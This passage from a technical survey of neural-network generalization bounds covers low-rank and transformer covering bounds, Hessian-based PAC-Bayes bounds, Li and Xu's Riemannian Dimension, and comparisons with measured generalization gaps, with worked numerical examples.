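At $q=0$ the number of examples needed is of order $h\times\text{rank}\times L^2$. If the weight matrices in the example network have rank exactly 10, this is 250,000, and the bound is $\sqrt{250{,}000/60{,}000}\approx2.0$ before constants and logarithms. With the theorem's published constants, the bound is about 80,000. The constants are large because the proof uses Dudley's integral and several union bounds.

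Each weight matrix in the example network has stable rank 10, but its exact rank may be anything up to 1,000. Suppose ten singular values in each layer equal the spectral norm and the other 990 each equal $t$ times the spectral norm. The third column below leaves out constants and logarithms, and the last column includes them.

| Size of the tail, $t$ | Best index $q$ | Interpolation bound | Drop the tail, then count |
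|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 18 | does not apply |

With full rank, $q=0$ gives 20, so a tail of one percent already removes nearly all of the benefit of low rank. The last column uses a simpler argument that needs only the margin. The counting proof lets each layer change by $1/(4L\kappa)=0.5\%$ of its spectral norm, so we can delete any tail smaller than that and cover the remaining rank-10 matrix with the precision left over. The interpolation bound is much larger in these cases because it measures the tail by its Frobenius norm and then allows for the worst case across all outputs.

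At $q=2$, the bound depends more strongly on width than the spectral bound does, so it does not reduce to the spectral bound. It is smaller only if $h<\kappa^2r$, where $r$ is the stable rank. The example network has $h=\kappa^2r$, so both bounds equal 46.

For convolutional layers, Ledent and colleagues replace the number of weights with the rank times the sum of the number of filters and the number of weights per filter. For the layer of 64 filters from the counting section, with 576 weights per filter, a rank of 10 lowers the count from 36,864 to 6,400. For deep linear networks, the number of examples needed approaches the rank of the product matrix times the sum of the input dimension and the number of classes, so depth no longer makes the bound worse.

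### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ledent and colleagues compared the leading terms of several bounds, without constants or logarithms, on trained networks. Their MNIST networks had three nonlinear hidden layers, with widths from 300 to 700. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each nonlinear one and chose the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 0.9 or above. They set the margin to the largest value that gave a margin loss of at most 0.1. As the width grew, the accuracy and the generalization gap stayed roughly constant, and the rank-based bounds grew more slowly than the others.

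Ledent and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, held the spectral norms at 1, and varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000. With a moderate fixed index, their bounds grew in proportion to width up to about 300, stayed nearly flat up to 700, and grew again beyond 800. The counting bound of Graf and colleagues grew linearly over the whole range. When Ledent and colleagues chose the best index for each layer at width 1,000, it was often 0 for the convolutional layers and moderate for the fully connected ones.

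These experiments show that the bounds respond to low rank when it is present. They provide less evidence about ordinary training, because the MNIST architecture and weight decay were chosen to produce low rank, and the CIFAR-10 results come from only one trained network per width. Ledent and colleagues state that the bounds are vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimized.

### A low-rank bound with a constant for every layer

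Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2025) reach a low-rank bound by peeling off layers instead of covering them. As Ledent and colleagues summarize it, the complexity for rank-$k$ layers is of order

$$C_1^L\,\kappa\,L\,k\,\sqrt{h/n}.$$

The proof is short and the result has no logarithms, which could help for shallow networks. But $\kappa$ keeps its full exponent, the rank enters linearly instead of as a square root, and $C_1$ is an unspecified constant. Ledent and colleagues estimate from the underlying theorem that $C_1$ is at least 11. For the example network with rank 10, the formula gives 65 if $C_1=1$ and about 10 million if $C_1=11$. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a more careful proof would remove the constant. Ledent and colleagues therefore used $C_1=1$ and $C_1=2$ in the MNIST comparison, values that favour the competing bound.

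### Transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of $T$ tokens (pieces of text), each represented by a vector of $h$ numbers. In each layer, an attention step replaces each vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from the whole sequence, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector separately. Sakai and Imaizumi analyse a simplified transformer with three matrices per layer. One determines the weights of the average, one transforms the vectors before averaging, and one is used in the feedforward step. Normalization keeps every vector at length 1 or less.

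The covering proof carries over because attention passes errors on in a controlled way. The attention weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so averaging never increases the largest error among the vectors. If an error changes each of the scores that determine the weights by at most $\eta$, the weights change by at most $2\eta$ in total. With spectral norms limited in advance, the main term of the bound is

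$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nT)}{n}}\;\sum_{W}\,\min_{0\le q\le2}\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^q\Big)^{\frac1{q+2}}\big(C^LL\big)^{\frac q{q+2}}h^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}},$$

where the outer sum runs over all $3L$ matrices and $C$ is a worst-case amplification per layer. We can pick the index separately for every matrix after training, at the cost of a union bound that adds about $L\ln(L+\ln h)$ nats up to a constant. For 12 layers of width 768 that is 35 nats.

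The bound depends on the sequence length $T$ because the cover must hold for all $nT$ token vectors. At $n=60{,}000$ and $T=512$, replacing $\ln n$ by $\ln(nT)$ raises the bound by only 25%. The norm-based bound of Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022) also contains a logarithm of $T$, which Trauger and Tewari (2024) remove by limiting the sum of the absolute values of all weights. The table compares the factors that multiply $1/\sqrt n$ when every spectral norm is bounded by a constant.

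| Bound | Rank at most $k$ | No limit on the rank | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and Imaizumi, one index fixed in advance | $\sqrt{kLh}$ | $\sqrt L\,h$ | $\sqrt{\ln T}$ |
| Edelman and colleagues | $C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt{kh}$ | $C^LL^{3/2}h$ | $\sqrt{\ln T}$ |
| Trauger and Tewari | $C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt k\,h$ | $C^LL^{3/2}h^{3/2}$ | none |

The last two rows use worst-case inequalities to replace the norms in the earlier bounds with ranks, so for a particular sparse matrix those bounds may be better than they appear in the table. The first row also omits a logarithm of $C^L$, and this logarithm is proportional to $L$. Including it, as Ledent and colleagues do, changes $\sqrt L$ to $L$. If we limit the Frobenius norms instead, the new bound has a smaller depth factor but grows as $h^{3/4}$, while the bound of Edelman and colleagues grows as $h^{1/2}$.

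Sakai and Imaizumi then measured such factors on BERT Miniatures, 24 released versions of the language model BERT with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768. They adapted their own leading factor and that of Edelman and colleagues to BERT's architecture and divided each by its value at the smallest depth or width. Their own factor grew more slowly with both depth and width. The comparison omits the bounds' constants and logarithms, and the theorem does not cover BERT's residual connections or its form of normalization. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at this scale.

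The best index was 0 for every matrix in all 24 models, so the experiment does not show a benefit from intermediate indices. Each attention matrix has rank at most 64 by construction. The feedforward matrices are not low-rank, and for them $q=0$ in effect counts the weights. A calculation by Sakai and Imaizumi helps explain why the best index was 0. If the singular values fall off as $i^{-a}$ with $a\ge1/2$, a positive index helps only when $C^LL$ is smaller than about $h^a$, where $h$ is the width, and the best index is then $1/a$. With $C=2$ and 12 layers, $C^LL$ is 49,152, or about $768^{1.6}$. At width 768, the singular values would have to fall off faster than $i^{-1.6}$ for a positive index to help.

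### Faster rates for transformers

The covering bounds above shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for $1/n$. They bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the network with the smallest training loss does on new data than the best possible predictor in a target class. Their result for transformers of any depth has the form

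$$\text{average excess risk}\;\le\;\frac{2M}{n}\big(1+\ln N(\varepsilon)\big)+8a\varepsilon+\text{(excess risk of the best transformer)},$$

where $a$ is the largest slope of the loss and $M$ combines this slope with the range of the outputs. Depth affects the bound through the covering number, which Li and colleagues bound using ranks or norms.

The faster rate comes from offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty from the usual average with random signs $\xi_i$:

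$$\frac1n\sum_i\xi_i\,g(x_i)-\frac\beta n\sum_ig(x_i)^2 .$$

A function $g$ with large values fluctuates more but also has a larger penalty, so the largest value among $N$ functions is on average at most $\ln N/(2\beta n)$, without a square root. Removing the square root helps only when the entropy is smaller than the number of examples $n$. For the example network with rank 10, the entropy is $11n$, so the bound becomes larger.

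The stated conditions are also too weak to guarantee this rate. Li and colleagues allow the absolute loss. Suppose that every input is the same, and that the label is $+1$ with probability $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt n}$ and $-1$ otherwise. If the only choices are to always predict $+1$ or always predict $-1$, minimizing the training loss picks the more frequent label in the sample. For large $n$ this choice is wrong with probability about 0.16, which raises the average loss by $2/\sqrt n$. The average excess risk is then about $0.3/\sqrt n$, far above order $1/n$. A rate of $1/n$ needs a further condition, such as a loss that curves upwards around its minimum, or labels with little noise.

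*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) assumes that the probability of the next token is proportional to a product of two factors, one common to all documents and one that depends on the document's hidden context. Without assumptions about the text, predicting the next token from counts of the preceding $m$ tokens is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 there are 900 million possible pairs, so a document would need about that many tokens to contain each pair once on average. The paper's risk bound for deep transformers depends on the architecture, the vocabulary size, the number of documents and their length. In the covering bounds a longer sequence only adds to the complexity, whereas in this model it also gives the transformer more evidence about the document's context.

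## Using an effective dimension instead of the weight count

The rank bounds require low-rank weight matrices. But a layer with a full-rank weight matrix may receive inputs that lie close to the span of a few directions, and changing its weights along the other directions hardly affects its output. A bound that counts only the directions that noticeably affect the output can be much smaller than one that counts every weight.

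### Covering with ellipsoids

Take one unit whose weight vector has length at most $R$. Let $F$ be the matrix of the inputs that the unit receives, with one row for each training example. If we change the weight vector by $u$, the unit's outputs before the ReLU change by $Fu$. The root-mean-square change is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$u^\top F^\top F\,u\le n\varepsilon^2 .$$

The changes $u$ that satisfy this form an ellipsoid. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of $F^\top F$, and it extends $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/\lambda_k}$ from the centre along the $k$-th axis, where $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$ are the eigenvalues. If the inputs have no component in some direction, the eigenvalue there is zero and the ellipsoid is infinitely long in that direction.

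To cover the ball of radius $R$ with such ellipsoids, we need many side by side along each axis that is shorter than the ball, but only one along each longer axis. The logarithm of the total is therefore a sum over the short axes. With the constants that Li and Xu use, the effective rank and the effective dimension are

$$r_{\rm eff}=\max\Big\{k:\lambda_kR^2\ge\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big\},\qquad d_{\rm eff}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r_{\rm eff}}\ln\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

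A direction exactly at the threshold adds $\frac12\ln4\approx0.7$ nats, and a direction below it adds nothing. Suppose each eigenvalue is a hundredth of the one before and $R^2\lambda_1/(n\varepsilon^2)=10{,}000$.

| Direction $k$ | $R^2\lambda_k/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | Nats at precision $\varepsilon$ | Nats at precision $\varepsilon/10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
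| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 and beyond | 0.0001 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10.0 | 18.0 |

The total is the same whether the unit has ten weights or a million. With 1,000 weights and all eigenvalues as large as the first, the total at precision $\varepsilon$ would be 5,645 nats.

When the eigenvalues decay fast, the effective dimension also depends only weakly on their scale. Multiplying every eigenvalue in the table by a million raises the effective dimension only from 10.0 to 40.8. For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, Li and Xu bound the effective dimension by a constant times the square of the logarithm of the scale. But if the eigenvalues fall only as $1/k$, multiplying them by a million multiplies the effective rank by a million, up to a maximum of the number of directions. So a large norm has little effect on this kind of bound only if the spectrum decays quickly.

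### A posterior shaped by the curvature

PAC-Bayes bounds lead to a similar sum of logarithms. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at the trained weights $w$, and let $\lambda_i$ now be its eigenvalues. The prior is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ around the initial weights $w_0$. For the posterior, we add noise to $w$ with variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2\lambda_i}$$

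along the $i$-th eigenvector. Flat directions keep the variance of the prior, while sharply curved ones get little noise. (Banerjee and colleagues shaped their noise in a similar way, but weight by weight.) If the loss is exactly quadratic, this posterior minimizes $n$ times the average loss plus the divergence, among all Gaussians centred at $w$. The noise raises the average loss, and $n$ times that rise plus the divergence equals

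$$\frac12\left[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\tau^2}+\sum_{i=1}^p\ln\big(1+n\tau^2\lambda_i\big)\right].$$

A direction with zero curvature adds nothing to the sum. A network with $K$ classes produces only $nK$ scores on the training set, and the main part of the Hessian depends on the weights only through the derivatives of these scores. It therefore has at most $nK$ nonzero eigenvalues. (The rest of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the scores themselves. It can have negative eigenvalues, and this limit does not apply to it.)

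With ten classes, the example network has at most 600,000 such eigenvalues, compared with 5 million weights. Even 600,000 is too many unless most of them are tiny, because the divergence has to stay below about 120,000 nats, which allows an average of at most 0.2 nats per eigenvalue.

MacKay used the Hessian in the early 1990s to measure how many directions in weight space the data determine. Reviving this idea, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, apply it to modern networks with the formula

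$$N_{\rm eff}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

An eigenvalue much larger than $z$ adds about 1 to the sum, and a much smaller one adds about 0. For the spectrum in the table, with $z=n\varepsilon^2/R^2$, the sum is 2.5. The sum counts directions without the logarithm. It also appears in the PAC-Bayes calculation, where it equals $2n$ times the rise in loss that the noise causes when $z=1/(n\tau^2)$.

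Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. As width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, which is known as double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training set, the effective dimension fell as width grew and followed the test loss. Among convolutional networks of different shapes, wide but shallow ones had a low training loss but a high test loss and a high effective dimension, while extra depth lowered the effective dimension. These results are correlations and don't provide a guarantee for a new network. The effective dimension also changes when we rescale the layers of a ReLU network without changing its function, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterization.

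*Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the rescaling problem with a PAC-Bayes bound. Its posterior uses a Hessian in which a threshold replaces the small eigenvalues, and the KL divergence between this posterior and the prior does not change under rescaling. This invariance depends on the choice of prior. A KL divergence stays the same when both distributions are rescaled in the same way, but a prior fixed before training with equal variance for every weight does not rescale with the network.

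### Sloppy spectra and an analytical bound

Whether the sum of logarithms is small depends on the spectra of real networks. In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found that the input correlations of typical classification datasets have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over an exponentially large range. The Hessians of networks trained on these datasets had the same pattern, which they call "sloppy". Networks trained on artificial datasets without this pattern generalized poorly.

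Yang and colleagues partly explain this by proving that the trace of the Hessian is at most a constant times the trace of the input correlation matrix. A bound on the trace limits how many eigenvalues can exceed any threshold, but it doesn't imply the exponential decay, which remains an empirical finding.

For a sloppy spectrum, the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $e^{-ci}$ for a small rate $c$. Suppose that $n\tau^2\lambda_i=10^6e^{-0.01i}$. This quantity is above 1 in about 1,400 directions, and $\tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1+n\tau^2\lambda_i)$ is about 4,850 nats. With $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, if the noisy network makes no training mistakes, the binary form of the PAC-Bayes bound limits its test error to at most 7.8%. This figure leaves out the distance term $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\tau^2)$, but it would be the same for a network with ten thousand weights or ten billion.

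The analytical bound of Yang and colleagues has this structure. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, restate it, and in the notation used here it is

$$R(Q)\le\frac{1}{4(n-1)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\ln\big(1+2(n-1)\tau^2\lambda_i\big)+\frac2c+\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\tau^2}\right],$$

where $r$ is the number of eigenvalues of absolute value at least $1/(2(n-1)\tau^2)$ and $2/c$ accounts for the remaining ones. (The printed formula lacks the factor $\tau^2$ that makes the logarithms independent of the units of the weights.) Chen and colleagues report that this bound is nonvacuous for fully connected networks and for LeNet on MNIST. The formula has no square root and no term for training error, which is reasonable only if the noisy network makes almost no training mistakes. Otherwise McAllester's form applies, and the bound is larger.

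### Why the prior is the obstacle

The Gaussian prior in these calculations has the same variance in every direction, so choosing it requires no information about which directions matter. Its weakness is the distance term. If training moved a layer of a million weights by a distance of 30, and we allow this term to be at most 1,200 nats, then $\tau$ must be at least 0.6. The posterior then also has noise of 0.6 per weight in the flat directions. This noise has a total length of about 600, twenty times the distance that training moved the layer.

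Adding large noise along flat directions causes no problem for a model that is linear in its weights, because a direction that is flat nearby is flat at any distance. The loss of a deep network may be flat only near the trained weights. The PAC-Bayes theorem still holds for the noisy network, since only the posterior, not the prior, depends on the Hessian, but the noisy network's training error may be much higher than the quadratic formula predicts. Replacing the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights would make the formula exact, but the training data would then determine the class of predictors, and the theorem would no longer apply.

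A better prior would put all its mass on the important directions in weight space, in a ball about as large as the weights. The bound would then depend on the effective dimension, without needing huge noise in the other directions. But the prior can't depend on the trained network, which determines the important directions. If the features (the outputs of the hidden layers) barely changed during training, as in the limit of infinitely wide networks, we could take the directions from the initial network. In ordinary training the features change, and the important directions change with them.

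### An exact expansion in terms of the learned features

Li and Xu solve this problem with a prior that draws the important directions at random. They first show that a deep network has relatively few sets of directions to choose from. Their starting point is an identity for a product of two matrices. If $W_1$ changes by $U_1$ and $W_2$ by $U_2$, the product $W_2W_1$ changes by exactly

$$(W_2+U_2)\,U_1+U_2\,W_1 .$$

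For a deep network, let $a_{l-1}$ be the input to layer $l$ in the trained network $w$. Let $g_l'$ be everything that happens after the multiplication in layer $l$, computed with the weights of another network $w'$. Then

$$f_{w'}(x)-f_w(x)=\sum_{l=1}^L\Big[g_l'(W_l'\,a_{l-1})-g_l'(W_l\,a_{l-1})\Big].$$

Successive terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the two networks. This equation is exact however far apart $w$ and $w'$ are, unlike a Taylor expansion. The counting proof also goes one layer at a time, but it uses the greatest possible length of each layer's input, whereas each term here keeps the trained network's actual features $a_{l-1}$.

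Let $F_{l-1}$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $a_{l-1}$ for the training examples, and let $M_l$ limit how much the later layers of nearby networks can amplify a change in the output of layer $l$. The sum of the squared changes in the scores over the training set is then at most

$$\sum_{l=1}^L L\,M_l^2\,\big\|F_{l-1}(W_l'-W_l)^\top\big\|_F^2 .$$

The factor $L$ comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The weight changes that keep this sum below $n\varepsilon^2$ form an ellipsoid, and each unit of layer $l$ contributes to it through the same matrix $A_l=LM_l^2F_{l-1}^\top F_{l-1}$. Layer $l$ has width $h_l$, and $h_0$ is the number of input coordinates. If we knew the important directions, the whole network would have effective dimension $\sum_lh_l\,d_{\rm eff}(A_l)$.

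### Drawing the subspace first

Li and Xu's prior is independent across layers. For each layer, it samples a rank $r$, then a uniformly random $r$-dimensional subspace of the layer's input space, and then the weights of all the units from a ball inside that subspace.

The drawn subspace doesn't have to equal the span $V$ of the trained network's $r$ most important directions, but it has to be close to it. Let $\bar V$ be the drawn subspace, $P_V$ and $P_{\bar V}$ the projections onto the two subspaces, and $G$ the matrix of the ellipsoid, so that a weight change $u$ is harmless if $u^\top Gu\le n\varepsilon^2$. Li and Xu require

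$$\big\|G^{1/2}(P_V-P_{\bar V})\big\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{4R}.$$

The two subspaces may therefore differ a lot in directions that have little effect on the scores. The rest of the argument bounds the prior mass near the trained weights $w$.

1. **Project the weights.** Take the point of $\bar V$ closest to $w$, and around it the ellipsoid in $\bar V$ on which $u^\top Gu\le n\varepsilon^2/16$.
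2. **Check that the ellipsoid fits.** The closeness condition keeps all $r$ eigenvalues of $G$ restricted to $\bar V$ at or above $3n\varepsilon^2/(16R^2)$. Every point of the ellipsoid is therefore within $R/\sqrt3$ of its centre, and the ellipsoid lies inside a ball of radius $1.58R$. The prior is uniform on this ball.
3. **Check that its points are close to $w$.** A point $w'$ of the ellipsoid differs from $w$ inside $\bar V$ and also by the part of $w$ that the projection removed, so $\|w'-w\|^2\le\frac43R^2$. Adding the effects of both parts gives at most $0.96\,n\varepsilon^2$, just inside the limit.
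4. **Compare the volumes.** The ratio of the ball's volume to the ellipsoid's gives a pointwise dimension of at most $\frac12\sum_{k\le r}\ln\big(40R^2\lambda_k/(n\varepsilon^2)\big)$, where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $G$.

Compared with the effective dimension, the constant 8 has become 40, which adds 0.8 nats per direction.

The prior must also pay for drawing a suitable subspace. A line through the origin in three dimensions takes two numbers to describe, and an $r$-dimensional subspace of an $h$-dimensional space takes $r(h-r)$. If all directions mattered equally, the log covering number of these subspaces would be about $r(h-r)$ times a logarithm. Li and Xu extend this classical result to ellipsoids. At precision $\eta$, and for a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, the pointwise dimension is at most

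$$\frac{h-r}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\ln\frac{C\max\{\lambda_k,\eta^2\}}{\eta^2}+\frac r2\sum_{k=1}^{h-r}\ln\frac{C\max\{\lambda_k,\eta^2\}}{\eta^2},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. An unimportant direction contributes only $\ln C$ to a sum, so the whole expression is of order $h\,d_{\rm eff}$.

The subspace takes few numbers to describe only because all the units of a layer see the same features and so share one subspace. In a layer of the example network with ten important feature directions, it takes 9,900 numbers to describe the subspace and 10,000 to describe the weights inside it. A general 10,000-dimensional subspace of the layer's million-dimensional weight space would take about 10 billion numbers to describe.

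Adding the two costs gives what Li and Xu call the Riemannian Dimension, after the geometry of curved spaces, in which the way we measure distance varies from point to point:

$$d_{\rm R}(w,\varepsilon)=\sum_{l=1}^L\Big[(h_l+h_{l-1})\,d_{\rm eff}(A_l)+\ln h_{l-1}+\ln n\Big].$$

The term $\ln h_{l-1}$ is for drawing the rank. The term $\ln n$ comes from a grid of radii, which lets the radius in $d_{\rm eff}$ depend on the norm of the trained weights instead of a limit fixed for the whole class. The bound on the gap is then roughly

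$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(h_l+h_{l-1})\,d_{\rm eff}(A_l)} .$$

### The example network

Suppose the features entering each layer of the example network have effective dimension 10. The sum is then $5\times2{,}000\times10=100{,}000$, and the bound is about 1.3, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the same rough measure, the bound from counting weights was 9.1 and the spectral bound was 46.

The logarithms add to this. Suppose the features have ten equally strong directions, all spectral norms are 1, and we need the scores to a precision of $\gamma/4$, as in the counting proof. Each direction then contributes 6.3 nats, for a total of 634,000 nats, and McAllester's form gives 2.3, still without the unspecified constants. This is close to the 2.4 for weight matrices of exact rank 10, as expected, since a subspace and the weights inside it take about as many numbers as a low-rank matrix. But the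 trained weight matrices can now have full rank, which removes the limitation Ledent and colleagues acknowledged, that low-rank features don't imply low-rank weights.

At a fixed effective dimension, quadrupling the width doubles the bound, as it does for the spectral bound. The bound can fall as the network gets wider only if the features also become simpler.

The logarithms also distinguish this bound from the norm-based ones. If we replace each $\ln x$ by the larger $x$, the sum over eigenvalues becomes a trace, and bounding the feature norms by products of spectral norms then gives a norm-based bound. For the example network, this is about 91 ignoring constants and logarithms, about twice the corresponding PAC-Bayes figure of 46.

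Li and Xu also propose using the complexity term as a penalty during training. The predictor that minimizes the training loss plus this penalty has a test loss at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\ln(2/\delta))/n}$ above that of any fixed predictor with complexity $d$. The guarantee is therefore strong when some network has both low test loss and low complexity, but using the penalty requires computing it.

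### Observing the features

The features that the theorem needs are only partly observable, because the distance in the chaining bound includes the change in loss on new data. In the unconditional theorem, Li and Xu therefore replace $F_l^\top F_l$ by

$$F_l^\top F_l+n\,\mathbb E\big[a_l\,a_l^\top\big],$$

where the expectation is over new inputs. This theorem holds for every network within the norm limit, but nobody can compute its complexity term from the training set.

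The observed spectrum can miss units that matter on new inputs. A unit that is active on one input in $n$ has about a 37% chance of being inactive on all $n$ training inputs. Out of 1,000 such units, about 370 would have no effect on the observed spectrum.

To get a bound that uses only the training set, Li and Xu assume a "subspace isomorphism". In the directions that are important on the training set, the second moments of the features on new data must be at most a constant times those on the training set. In all other directions, they must be at most a constant times the threshold below which the effective rank ignores a direction. The condition must hold for every layer, every weight setting within the norm limit and every scale $\varepsilon$ up to a fixed maximum. Li and Xu describe verifying it as an open problem, and suggest deriving it from regularity of the features or avoiding it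 by splitting the sample.

Read literally, the condition is too strong for ReLU networks. With two hidden layers, a network can contain a unit that computes

$$\phi\big(\phi(\langle u,x\rangle)-c\,\phi(\langle v,x\rangle)-c\,\phi(-\langle v,x\rangle)\big)$$

for some vectors $u$ and $v$. For large $c$, this unit is active only on a thin wedge of inputs that are almost perpendicular to $v$. If the input distribution is continuous, we can choose $c$ so large that the wedge contains no training input but still has positive probability. The unit is then invisible in the training set, and at a fine enough scale it violates the condition. Shrinking the weights keeps the network within the norm limit without changing the wedge. The bound itself uses only scales above a cutoff, so a condition restricted to those scales would be enough, and this argument does not exclude it. It would still have to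 hold for all weight settings at once, which is a form of uniform convergence for the features.

A further difficulty is that the amplification limits $M_l$ must hold for all nearby networks and for new inputs, not only at the trained weights. In their experiments, Li and Xu use the product of the later layers' spectral norms at the trained weights, which they note does not by itself establish the limit. Because the $M_l$ are inside the logarithms, Li and Xu describe the bound as having no explicit dependence on depth. But if every layer has spectral norm 2, $\ln M_l$ grows in proportion to the number of later layers, which brings back the depth factor of the counting bound.

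A large $M_l$ can also raise the effective rank. If the eigenvalues of the features fall as $1/k^2$, multiplying $M_l$ by 16 multiplies the effective rank by 16. The Riemannian Dimension was still roughly a thousand times $n$ on the MNIST networks that Li and Xu trained.

### Measuring behaviour instead of weights

All these effective dimensions depend on the network's parametrization, since rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the Hessian, the weight norm and the matrices $A_l$. The pointwise dimension avoids this problem if we measure distance by differences in loss, because two weight vectors that compute the same function then have the same neighbours. Li and Xu interpret a large neighbourhood as a form of flatness that rescaling cannot change. Their Riemannian Dimension uses ellipsoids in weight space, so it is not exactly invariant, but rescaling affects it mainly through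 the logarithms.

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, separate the two effects inside the KL divergence. They call two weight vectors behaviourally equivalent if they give the same predictions on every input. Drawing weights from $Q$ and recording only the resulting behaviour $b$ gives a distribution $Q_{\rm b}$ over behaviours, and the prior gives $P_{\rm b}$ in the same way. Then

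$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\rm b}\|P_{\rm b})+\mathbb E_{b\sim Q_{\rm b}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\,|\,b)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,b)\big).$$

The last term measures how differently the posterior and the prior spread their mass among weight vectors with the same behaviour. This difference has no effect on the training or test error.

Suppose the prior gives equal mass to eight weight settings, four of which compute the same function, and the posterior puts all its mass on one of those four. Its divergence from the prior is $\ln8\approx2.1$ nats, of which $\ln2\approx0.7$ comes from choosing the function and $\ln4\approx1.4$ from choosing one of the four settings that compute it. A posterior spread evenly over those four settings makes the same predictions with a divergence of only 0.7 nats.

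Honavar and colleagues prove in general that, among all posteriors with the same distribution over behaviours, the smallest divergence from the prior is $\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\rm b}\|P_{\rm b})$. A posterior attains this minimum if it spreads its mass within each behaviour as the prior does. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to this posterior, so the bound holds with the smaller divergence.

As the counting bound showed, the known exact symmetries of the hidden units save little. Larger savings would have to come from weight vectors that compute nearly the same function, but these count as different behaviours under exact equivalence. The behaviour term is also hard to compute, because it requires the total prior density of all weight vectors that compute a given function.

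We can also estimate an effective dimension from the functions a network computes, without referring to its weights. Let $Z(n)$ be the average of $e^{-n\times\text{training loss}}$ over the prior, which depends only on which functions the prior produces and how often. Chen and colleagues define the learning capacity as $n^2$ times the second derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $n$. For a quadratic loss whose Hessian has rank $q$, and a broad prior, it equals $q/2$. The first derivative of $\ln Z$ is approximately minus the test loss, so the learning capacity measures how quickly the test loss falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues estimated it by training 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes.

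| Network | Dataset | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 (text) | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 |

The capacities are at most about 2% of the number of weights, although the uncertainties for MNIST are nearly as large as the estimates. The method uses the loss on held-out examples, so it describes how complex a trained network is but does not bound its test error.

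## Comparing the bounds with measured generalization gaps

The example network is hypothetical, so it has no test error to compare with its bounds. For trained networks, we can measure the generalization gap on held-out data, and the bounds of the preceding sections are far larger than this gap. Some of the bounds rise and fall with the gap, but others move in the opposite direction.

### Setting up the comparison

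Margin bounds hold for every margin $\gamma$ at once, so we can choose $\gamma$ after training. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but raises the margin loss. Tuning $\gamma$ cannot make a very loose bound informative, because $\kappa$ is at least $1/2$ at any usable margin. Ignoring constants, the example network's spectral bound is 46 at $\kappa=10$ and would still be 2.3 at $\kappa=1/2$.

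Comparing networks requires one rule for choosing $\gamma$. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter train every network until 99% of the training examples have a margin of at least 10, and set $\gamma=10$. The margin loss is then at most 0.01, and all the networks meet the same stopping criterion, whatever the size of their training set.

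Most published comparisons leave out constants and logarithms, so the resulting numbers can show a trend but are not guarantees. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, a satisfactory bound should be small, depend on width and depth as the gap does, apply to the network that training actually produced, grow with the share of random labels, and shrink with $n$ as fast as the gap. When they wrote, no known bound met the first four criteria together.

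We can also express a measured gap as a divergence in nats. If a network makes no training mistakes and has test error $r$, the bound from the binary form of the PAC-Bayes theorem would equal $r$ when the divergence between posterior and prior is about $-n\ln(1-r)$. For a gap of 0.021 with 60,000 examples, this is about 1,270 nats.

### Wider networks on MNIST

Li and Xu trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers have 2,048 units, and the other seven have the same width $h$, between 64 and 4,096. Every network had a training error of at most 0.0002. In the table, the spectral quantity is the bound of Bartlett and colleagues after dividing by the margin, and the VC figure is $pL\ln p$. The last column gives the bound on the gap derived from the Riemannian Dimension $d_{\rm R}$, without constants.

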